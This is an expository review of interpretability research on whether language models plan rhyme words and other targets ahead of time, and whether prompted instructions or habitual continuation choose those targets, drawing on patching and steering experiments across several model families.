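# How far prompted instructions set the targets of a language model's internal planning

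## What would it mean for an instruction to set a model's plan?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some models also represent a later part of their output before they reach it. For example, a model starting a line of verse may already represent the word that will end the line, and may choose the words in between so that this word fits. Researchers call this planning. The later word is the *target*, but a target can also be a sound, a length or some other property of the output.

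The target could be set by an *instruction*, an explicit statement in the prompt of what the output must be like, or by the *habitual continuation*, what usually follows this kind of text in the model's training data. In everyday use, the two mostly lead to the same output. If someone asks for a rhyming couplet and gets one, we can't tell whether the instruction set the target, because couplets in the training data usually rhyme anyway. Separating the two requires some background on how models compute and how researchers intervene in that computation.

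### Where a plan could sit

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Each run is called a *forward pass*. During a pass, every token position has its own list of numbers, called its *activations*, which successive layers revise. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components as multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within a position, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Attention in these models lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

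Suppose a model has just processed an instruction and the first line of a couplet. At the newline token, its activations can reflect everything in the prompt, but the model has not yet generated any of the second line. If those activations already represent the last word of that line, the model can use that representation at every later position.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) splits planning into two stages. *Forward planning* creates a representation of the target at an earlier position, and *backward planning* uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a causal condition for each stage. The representation must cause the model to produce the target later than the next token, and it must cause the model to produce a context that suits the target. One of the paper's test sentences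 begins "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun, and if its representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an", both conditions hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would probably come next whatever the capital was, so this case involves no backward planning.

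One of the two stages can occur without the other. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the representation of the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models they tested switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the words of the original line did.

A model can also skip both stages and *improvise*, choosing each word as it comes, without any earlier representation of the target influencing the choice.

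Maar and colleagues also distinguish *implicit* plans, which exist only in activations, from *explicit* plans, which the model writes out. Many current models reason in text before they answer, so a model might write "the last word should be *stone*" before composing the line. The written note then works much like a new instruction in the prompt. Researchers studying implicit planning therefore have to switch off written reasoning or measure before the model has written anything.

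### How researchers look for a target

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, those activations contain information about the rhyme, but the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activation at one position and layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this with first lines of verse that called for different rhymes. If the second line switches to the rhyme called for by the first prompt, the copied activation affected the choice of rhyme, and its position is a *planning site*. In the largest model of each of three families, probes read the coming rhyme well at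 the newline, but patching there redirected the rhyme in only one, Google's Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded in up to 63% of samples. The other models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Researchers therefore have to locate the planning site separately for each model, and some models may have none at the newline, where one would first look.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying a whole state. To build the direction, Maar and colleagues take 85 first lines from one *rhyme family* (words that rhyme with one another, such as "night" and "light") and 85 from another. They average the activations at the same position within each set, subtract one average from the other, and multiply the difference by 1.5. They then add the result to the activations at a single token while the model runs. If the second line now ends with a rhyme from the other family,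 the model was using information at that token to pick its rhyme.

Finally, researchers can break activations down into *features*, which are directions that a person can interpret. An auxiliary network called a transcoder finds them by learning to reproduce an MLP layer's output from a few active parts. Lindsey and colleagues used features to show that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" before it begins the couplet line that ends in that word. But features are not labelled as plans, and Hanna and Ameisen observe that the "accountant" feature seems simply to represent the word wherever it appears. A newer method instead describes an activation in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) edited such a description of a couplet's planned ending and turned the edit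 back into a steering direction, which changed the ending about half the time.

### Two answers to what chooses the target

A language model conditions on its whole prompt, so the instruction is part of what predicts the next word. Even the tendency to comply comes from training on text in which requests precede fitting replies. In this loose sense, everything a model writes is habitual. An experiment can test the narrower question of whether the target changes when the instruction changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same, and whether it still changes when the instruction calls for an outcome that rarely follows such text.

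On the *instruction account*, it does. The model forms a representation of whatever the instruction requires, common or rare, and writes towards it.

On the *habit account*, the model represents the usual ending for similar text, and a new instruction leaves that representation largely unchanged. The model may still comply, either because the instruction asked for the usual ending or because something overrides the habitual target late in the line.

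A real model can fall anywhere between these two extremes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, includes a set called Memo Trap, in which the instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase. One prompt asks for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow", the start of a proverb that ends in "fonder". Across most model families of the time, accuracy fell as models grew, and GPT-4 scored below chance. Those scores don't describe current systems, but the design is still a clear example of the conflict. Because the disputed word is the very next one, a model can pass or fail without planning anything. To test planning, the prompt would have to stop before the quote begins, and the experimenter would have to find out which ending the model already represents.

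### The two-by-two test

The closest existing template comes from work on facts. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction, so any difference in the answer comes from the instruction. The researchers count a pair as correct only if the model answers "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other. This is stricter than scoring each prompt separately, because a model that always answers "Paris" gets half the prompts right but none of the pairs.

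The same logic applies to couplets if the experimenter also varies the opening line. The experimenter could use two opening lines, one ending in "fright" and one in "alone", and two instructions, one asking for a second line that rhymes with "light" and the other for one that rhymes with "stone". The instructions need to name the word to rhyme with. If they said "rhyme with the line above", an obedient model would change its target whenever the opening line changed, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether it was following the instruction or rhyming out of habit.

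The numbers below are invented. Each is the probability that the *planned* end word rhymes with "light". To measure it, the experimenter would copy the activations at the planning site into a neutral run, whose prompt asks for a line of verse without favouring any rhyme, and count how often the resulting line ends in a rhyme for "light". The site must come after both the instruction and the opening line, because copying activations from the instruction's own words would amount to changing the instruction.

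| Invented probabilities | Instruction: rhyme with "light" | Instruction: rhyme with "stone" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line ends in "fright" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Opening line ends in "alone" | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The *instruction effect* is the average change from one column to the other with the opening line fixed. For "fright" the change is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and for "alone" it is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the average is 0.64. The *habit effect* is the average change from one row to the other with the instruction fixed. The two changes are 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, so the average is 0.24. In this imaginary model the instruction has the larger effect, but the opening line still pulls the plan towards its own rhyme even though the instruction has made that rhyme irrelevant.

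A second model could have 0.92 and 0.84 in the top row and 0.10 and 0.02 in the bottom row. Its instruction effect would be 0.08 and its habit effect 0.82. But the two models are hard to tell apart in the top left and bottom right cells, where instruction and habit agree (0.90 and 0.02 for the first model, 0.92 and 0.02 for the second). An experiment that uses only ordinary couplets measures only those two cells.

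Both instructions in the table ask for common rhymes, which makes the test too easy for the instruction account to pass. A harder test would ask for an ending that few poems have, such as "ledger". Suppose the instruction raises the planned probability of "ledger" from 0.001 to 0.35, while "night" remains the most likely ending at 0.50. An experimenter who recorded only the most likely ending would report no effect. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that avoids this mistake. In its basic form, the score is the probability of a chosen answer with the added context minus its probability without it, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Here the score is about 0.35, which shows that the instruction changed the plan substantially even though the most likely ending stayed the same.

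The experiment also needs a control for the mention of "stone", which might by itself make the word and its rhymes more likely. Asking the model to *avoid* any rhyme for "stone" repeats the word but reverses the instruction. If the planned rhyme moves towards "stone" under both wordings, the experiment has measured the effect of the mention, and the instruction itself may have had no effect.

### A third possibility: no early target

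A third imaginary model might show 0.03 in all four cells, no higher than the neutral run without a patch, and still write second lines that end as instructed nine times out of ten. Such a model either forms no target before the line begins and arrives at the ending as it writes, or forms a target somewhere other than the site the experimenter chose.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign of planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed a couplet with a good rhyme. Its working hypothesis is that the model improvised, with cues of sound and theme combining late to select the word. Early targets seem even rarer outside verse. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in general text, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result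 for written reasoning. Predictions of later tokens grew worse with distance, and longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular, repetitive structure.

All of these are failures to detect something. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point that a failed detection is evidence only about the instrument and cases tested, and does not show that the thing is absent from the whole model. A flat table of 0.03s would justify concluding that this patch can move no target at the newline, but not that the model has no plan.

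### What each answer predicts

| | Instruction sets the target | Habit sets the target | No early target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or steer before the line begins, using a run with a different instruction and the same opening line | The ending follows the other instruction, and the words before it change to suit | The ending barely moves, though a run with a different opening line does move it | Neither kind of run moves the ending; only changes close to the last word do |
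| Instruction and habit conflict | The model represents the required ending from the start, even a rare one | The model represents the usual ending first, and any compliance comes late | The model represents neither ending, and the outcome depends on the words it has already written |
| The model breaks the instruction | The line heads for the required ending and misses it | The line runs smoothly to the usual ending | The line reaches a point where no suitable word fits |

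The first row shows why successful steering does not by itself settle whether an instruction sets the plan. If a researcher installs a target and the model writes towards it, the model evidently can use a target of that kind. What normally supplies the target remains open, and the answer depends on where the steering direction came from. Maar and colleagues derive theirs from contrasting first lines, and Ma and Rui patch between runs whose first lines call for different rhymes. Both experiments change only the row of the two-by-two table.

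In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) used pairs of prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" that differed only in the number. They let Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write up to the point where the shorter sentence would end, then inserted activations from the prompt asking for the shorter sentence at the token just after the number. The score of the closing word rose sharply, so the model was ready to stop at the shorter length. This is an instruction effect on a length target, in the sense defined above, but the patch acts on the instruction's own tokens and so does not show a plan at a later site. When the model had to infer a length from earlier examples in the prompt, it stored that length in much the same form as a stated one, so an observer could not tell from the representation alone where the target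 came from.

Lindsey and colleagues hint at how an instruction could act separately from the material it applies to. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku sentences to complete that called for the opposite of "small". When they suppressed the features for "antonym" and put in those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym of "small" instead, in English, French and Chinese. The swap changed the operation without changing the word it applied to. Because the answer was again the next word, this is evidence about how a model represents a request, not about planning.

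Hanna and Ameisen's sentences about occupations show why the most informative cases are those where the plan conflicts with the model's default. "A" is more common than "an" in English. Deleting the features for the planned noun hurt the models' choice of article only when the correct article was "an", and strengthening them helped almost only then. When "a" was correct, the models could choose it with little help from the plan, so an experimenter who tested only those sentences could have concluded that the planning features did nothing.

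Failures are the hardest case to interpret from the finished text. A line that ends on the usual rhyme despite the instruction is consistent with the habit account, but the model could also have represented the required rhyme at the newline and lost it five words later. Successes are ambiguous too, because a model can plan the usual rhyme and switch to the required word late in the line. In both cases, the experimenter needs the line itself and a measurement of the model's internal state from before the line begins.

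## What does steering show about how a planned rhyme is pursued?

The best-known evidence that a language model plans its rhymes comes from one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. A model could manage both by improvising: it could write something about hunger and, on reaching the last word, pick one that fits in sound and meaning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

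### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers traced where "rabbit" came from by building an *attribution graph*, a map of which features raised or lowered other features and, in the end, the score of the output word. They found that an important part of the path to "rabbit" ran through the newline token, which comes before the second line.

Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features then activate features for possible ending words, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the word features activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next token. The target at the newline is therefore a set of at least two candidate words.

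An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, in which a transcoder with 30 million features replaces the MLP layers but only approximates them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by steering the real model. At the newline, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, or injected features for other words and rhymes. The probability of the final word shifted as the graph predicted. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit".

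The evidence so far is for forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like" in the middle of the line. A second graph, traced back from "like", contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted a group of features that are normally active just before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a convenient way to get from a hungry man to a rabbit, but not to "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote a transition that suited "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

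They then tested whether position mattered by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature from a different poem, at one token after another. The probability of ending on "green" changed only when they steered at the newline, and steering even a token or two later had no effect. The injection is the more informative half of the test, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline.

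The rhyme may also reach the second line by routes other than the newline. The sweep applied one set of feature directions at different tokens, and other features on "grab it" may store its sound. Maar and colleagues point out that the Claude study did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line, which mattered a great deal in the models they tested.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the effect beyond the carrot couplet by injecting "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both steered lines, the earlier words prepare for the new ending. Other steered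 lines fit the injected word less naturally. In a poem about a bot named Claude, "Whose responses were never flawed" became "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". One line steered towards "rabbit" ended in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In each of the others, either the model had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the method can't show which. They also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published cases from these successes. The carrot couplet therefore shows that this kind of planning exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

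A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives a similar but messier result on the same couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered it using an edited description of its newline activation, in which they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Some completions were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation instead of adding a direction to it had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 may hold the plan at a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstructed activation was too inexact.

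### The same question in 23 open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments because the model is closed, and training a transcoder of this kind is expensive even for a modest open model. Maar and colleagues used averages instead. They tested 23 open models from four families: Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. The models have between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets.

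The material consists of 10 rhyme families with 105 first lines each, all generated by Anthropic's Claude models. Besides the 85 lines per family that go into the steering vectors, the researchers hold back 20 for testing. They steered between 20 ordered pairs of families, for example from "-ing" to "-air". As a formula, the steering vector from family A to family B, at a given layer and token position, is

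s = m × (mean activation over B's lines − mean activation over A's lines), with m = 1.5.

The subtraction removes what the two sets of lines share, such as being English verse, and keeps their average difference, which is mainly the rhyme. The activation for one test line from family A can be written as A's mean plus a remainder d specific to that line. Adding s with a multiplier of m = 1 would give B's mean plus d, which changes the average rhyme information and keeps the rest of the line's activation. With m = 1.5, the result overshoots B's mean by half the distance between the two means. The researchers found that m = 1 often works, but that slightly larger values work more consistently because they make up for errors in estimating the means. For the most capable models, a handful of lines from each family, or even one, gave a usable vector.

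They add the vector either at the last word of the first line or at the newline after it. Each of the 20 test lines gets 50 continuations, so every condition yields 1,000 couplets. The reported figures use whichever layer and position worked best for each model, so they are closer to the maximum effect than to a typical one.

In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct rhyme. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst, the base versions of the smallest Gemma 3 and of Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models rhymed better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions.

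Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present from 1 billion parameters upwards. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a plan. Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. But an activation on "brick" has to represent how "brick" sounds, whether or not the model has planned anything. If steering makes it represent a word in "-ain" instead, a model that improvises without planning would also end the next line in "-ain", because it would take the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Last-word steering therefore shows where the rhyme information is stored, but not that the model has already turned it into a target.

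Steering on the newline is harder to explain away, since a newline has no sound of its own, but it worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui repeated the method on the largest model in each of three families and also found that only Gemma-3-27B responded there. One observation in Gemma 2 9B suggests that the information at the newline concerns the next line. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, another kind of auxiliary network that finds features, to identify a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also active on the newline after the first line, but not on the newline after the second. Both newlines follow a word ending in "-ight", so a feature that only recorded the preceding sound should be active on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't respond to newline steering, a similar feature is active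 on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

Even in the two Gemma models, later tokens get information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line as well as from the newline. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the last word, to the newline, or to both. The model still planned its rhymes well with either one blocked, but it could not with both blocked. It did best with neither blocked.

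The open models also seem to plan less specifically than Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "tight", steering towards a single word, "night" or "light", changed that word's probability by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. These models mostly represent in advance a sound that many words share.

### Do the words in between fit the new rhyme?

Changing the last word is not enough to show backward planning, because a model could write the same line as before and swap the ending. Maar and colleagues check this with a regeneration test. They delete the last word of a finished second line and have the model complete what remains, with no heading and no first line. If "And stood for years, enduring every" was written to lead to a word in "-ick", the model should complete it with such a word more often than chance. To estimate chance, they count how often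 the other rhyme families turn up by accident.

Every model beat chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one, so steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, a line about a bird's wing changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

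The regeneration test evaluates only the finished line. To see when steering takes effect, the researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of the second line. They counted the tokens at which the most likely next word differed, and those at which the two probability distributions diverged by more than a fixed threshold. In one Gemma 3 27B couplet steered from "-ee" to "-ight", the most likely next word had already changed after the line's opening word, "Now", but the distributions didn't diverge strongly until a later comma. Among the couplets with reliable rhymes, how early the first change came had little to do with whether the rhyme succeeded. Sometimes a model produced a fitting rhyme word too soon, before the line could naturally end.

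Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and found no such adaptation in Qwen-3, so the strength of backward planning in that family is disputed.

### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced how the plan gets from the newline to the words that depend on it. An attention layer has many *heads*, each copying its own kind of information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, seemed to carry the plan. To test them, the researchers ran the model without steering and replaced only these two heads' outputs with their outputs from a steered run. They did this at a point in the second line where the steered and unsteered models preferred different continuations.

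The measure is a difference in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It is negative when the original continuation scores higher and positive when the steered one does.

| First line ends in | Original / steered continuation | Unsteered | Two heads replaced | Fully steered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | "every trick" / "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
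| "pain" | "in vain" / "quite sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "wing" | "where … sing" / "bathed … light" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "height" | "day … night" / "the … sing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the first row, steering moves the difference by 5.48 + 2.6 = 8.08, and replacing the two heads moves it by 4.61 + 2.6 = 7.21, or 89% as much. The unsteered model is about 13 times as likely to write "every" as "sun", while with the two heads replaced it is about 100 times as likely to write "sun" as "every". The percentage alone can mislead, however. In the last row, replacing the heads recovers 66% of the effect, but the difference is still negative, so the model would still be more likely to write its original continuation.

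The range of 59% to 93% comes from four couplets, examined at points where steering made a large difference, so it may not hold for verse in general. Throughout the second line, the heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. But what they copy affects the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. The MLP layers that follow turn the copied information into particular words. So the model has the rhyme available at every step and uses it where the choice of words begins to limit the possible endings.

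### Planning an answer

The same study applied the method to a task without verse. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggested one noun or the other. Before each question, two worked examples, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane", showed the model the form of the answer. The researchers then steered the model within the question or just after it, before the answer began. When they steered from "eye" towards "heart", the model wrote "heart" more often. It also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often, before it reached the noun. This held in all 23 models.

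Steering only partly succeeded in producing the other noun when a question strongly suggested one. It worked better on neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered. The heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contributed little to these answers, and a different head, in layer 39, seemed to matter most. The model apparently has no general planning circuit for both tasks.

One objection to the article test is that the vector might only favour "a", and the model might then choose a noun that can follow it. A further experiment with Gemma 3 27B addresses this objection. In one question, there were seven keys and four were lost. The answer begins "Now there", so the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model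 never wrote "1". Since the verb alone did not produce "1", the vector must have changed something about the answer too. But this question was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the number in fewer than one case in ten on average across the test questions.

### Pursuing a target and choosing one

When Lindsey and colleagues inject "green" at the newline, the model can still attend to the heading's request for a rhyming couplet and to the first line, which ends in "grab it". It nevertheless writes what Anthropic calls a sensible but no longer rhyming line that ends in "green". The part of the model that builds the line towards an ending therefore works from the representation at the newline, even when no search for a rhyme put it there, so pursuing a target is separable from choosing one. Nothing later in the line reliably compares the target with the request and corrects it,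 at least in the 70% of cases where the injected word prevailed. In the other 30%, the first line may have overridden the injection, or the injection may have been too weak.

Steering on the last word of the first line doesn't separate the two in the same way. If steering makes the model represent "brick" as ending in "-ain" and the model closes the next line with "rain", the written couplet doesn't rhyme, but the model has still chosen its rhyme in the normal way, from information that was altered before the choice. In the "green" case, the intervention overrides a choice the model has already made.

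Adding an artificial target may prove little about the targets a model forms itself. Ma and Rui raise this concern about their own patching results: a representation placed at the newline might influence the output even if the model never reads that position in normal operation. Suppression helps to answer the concern for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing the "rabbit" features adds no foreign word, yet it changes both the line's ending and the words leading up to it, so the model must have been using a target it had formed itself.

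We can't tell from the prompts used so far where that target came from. Maar and colleagues put "A rhyming couplet:" before every first line, both when they built the steering vectors and when they tested them. Because the heading precedes the lines of both rhyme families, its contribution cancels in the subtraction. The vector can capture the difference between "-ing" and "-air", but not the effect of being asked to rhyme. Only the regeneration test omits the heading, and by then the model has already written the line. Neither this study nor the one on Claude reports steering a couplet after removing the heading.

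The heading "A rhyming couplet:" adds to the difficulty because it is both an instruction and a label. It states what the output must be like, but similar labels also stand above couplets in books and on web pages, where rhymes normally follow. The instruction account and the habit account therefore both predict that "rabbit" and "habit" will be present at the newline, that suppressing one will bring out the other, and that the model will write towards "green" if "green" takes their place. The steering results show that the target can be replaced, but they don't favour either account.

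Some evidence suggests that a model can pursue a planned word, at least over short distances, without being asked for verse. Hanna and Ameisen took features for particular upcoming words from couplets and injected them into the openings of simple children's stories. The larger Qwen-3 models sometimes built a whole phrase, such as "in the night", around the injected word, but only a minority of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and prepared for it.

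An experiment on how the model chooses its planned rhymes is still missing, and it would be easy to run. It would give the model the carrot line without its heading and check whether "rabbit" and "habit" still appear at the newline. If they do, the verse alone is enough to produce them. If they don't, the heading contributed, and the next step would be to find out whether the model had treated it as a request or as a label.

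## Which part of the prompt supplies the rhyme target?

At least three things in the prompt could lead a model to plan a rhyme: the words that ask for one, the last word of the first line, and the form of the text, such as its line breaks or an earlier rhyming couplet. Removing the heading from the carrot couplet would test only one of these.

A model needs a rule (the next line should rhyme with this one) and a sound ("-ight") to plan "night" after a line ending in "fright". In an ordinary couplet, only the last word of the first line can supply the sound. The rule could come from the request, from the look of the text or from both. An instruction to end the next line with "stone" specifies the target itself, so the sound of the first line is irrelevant.

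### Where the sound comes from

Ma and Rui traced the rhyme sound by activation patching, using five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, a woman feels a sudden sense of "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. Both prompts end with the start of the second line, "and hoped that", and the model writes the rest. The researchers copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one position and one layer at a time, and drew 20 continuations per pair. "And hoped that someone would appear" counts as a success because it rhymes with "fear", which appears only in the other prompt.

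Patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in up to 74% of samples in Qwen3-32B and up to 86% in Llama-3.1-70B, neither of which responds to patching at the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers, but the effect drops sharply around layer 30, just as patching the newline begins to work. The newline effect peaks at 63% at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the result rests on only five pairs, whose rates range from 40% to 90%.

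The crossover suggests that Gemma-3-27B copies the sound from the last word to the newline. Before layer 30, only the last word holds the sound in a form that later tokens use. Once the newline has its own copy, changing the sound at the last word has little effect.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that do the copying. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word, and found three that attend to almost nothing else. Replacing the outputs of those three had almost no effect, but replacing the outputs of the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they isolated the path from the last word through these five heads to the newline. They changed only the last word's activation, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. The rhyme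 switched in 57% of samples, about nine-tenths of the rate from replacing the whole newline activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The two prompts in each pair contain the same request and have the same layout, so only the last word can explain which rhyme the model switches to. But the request or the layout may still explain why the model rhymes at all. The five heads might copy the sound because of the request for a rhyme in the heading, because the text looks like verse, or because they do so at every line break. Ma and Rui's results fit all three explanations.

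### Couplets compared with ordinary text

The same study compares couplets with ordinary text, which might seem to show what the request contributes. Ma and Rui had the models continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large, varied text collection, and used 1,000 of them to train the general-text probes mentioned earlier. At eight tokens, those probes did no better than word frequencies at any layer.

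The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. The rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the newline, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than probes had predicted tokens eight positions ahead in ordinary text. They also did better than probes inside the second line, even though those were closer to the rhyme word. The newline's accuracy advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage.

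Ma and Rui use the ordinary text as a control, but this comparison does not show that the request for a rhyme made the difference. The couplet prompts have a heading that asks for rhyme, but they are also verse, and they contain a word that narrows down the answer. If a model often rhymes "fright" with "night", a probe can learn to predict "night" from an activation that represents only "fright", even if the model has formed no target.

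Probing can mislead about which position supplies the rhyme target. In Gemma-3-12B, the newline has a clear advantage in probing, but replacing its activation at every layer redirected the rhyme in none of 100 samples. Replacing the last word's activation at every layer redirected it in 90.

To separate the effect of the request from that of the genre, the comparison would also need prompts with verse but no request for rhyme, and prompts with a request for rhyme attached to ordinary prose.

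### A rhymed example without a request

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used prompts that contained verse but no request. The experiments include the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained only to predict text. The model never rhymed on single-line prompts, but it rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt opened with a rhyming couplet.

In one of the longer prompts, the first two lines end in "night" and "light", the third ends in "about", and the fourth stops just before its last word. A good completion would be "out" or another word that rhymes with "about". The prompt contains no instruction to rhyme, so the demonstration in the opening couplet was enough to make the model do it. The couplet can only supply the rule that paired lines rhyme. The target sound comes from the third line, since "night" and "light" don't rhyme with "about".

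We don't know which property of the demonstration mattered. The two extra lines rhyme, but they also make the prompt longer and more recognisable as a poem. Adding two unrhymed lines of the same length would distinguish these explanations. We also don't know how much a request would add, especially in a model trained to follow instructions.

When Jacopin wrapped the rhyme words in HTML bold tags, the rate also rose, from 78% to 81%. Jacopin takes this as direct evidence that the model learned from poems on web pages. A rise of three percentage points is weak support for that claim, but the tags are an example of how the look of the text could provide a cue.

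A heading without an example can also be enough to make a model rhyme. The follow-up paper *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on the single lines with headings from Maar and colleagues, and the model rhymed 60% of the time without steering. Another small model rhymed after an example with no heading, but neither study tests the two cues against each other.

Instruction-tuned models may treat the heading as a request. In some of the continuations that Maar and colleagues print for Gemma 2 9B, the model finishes the couplet and then offers to write another, or explains that "brick" and "trick" rhyme. A chat assistant replies to a user this way, whereas a book of poems would go on to the next poem. But these remarks come after the couplet, so they don't show whether the heading worked as a request when the model chose its rhyme.

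Position within a line may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen found features in the larger Qwen-3 models that they label "near end of a line of poetry". In one couplet they show in detail, these features become active about halfway through the second line and stay active until the model produces the rhyme word. If the features respond to the layout of verse, that layout could help determine when the model applies the rule, even if a request supplied the rule.

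### An inert newline in a small model

The first version of Jacopin's April paper reported that the steering result from Claude 3.5 Haiku held in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, based on the finding that steering worked at only one position. A correction in July 2026 withdrew part of that claim. The effective position was the final token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, and the same intervention at the newline did nothing. Steering just before a word can change that word whether or not the model planned it. Steering with random features also had most of its effect at that position, though the effect was much weaker.

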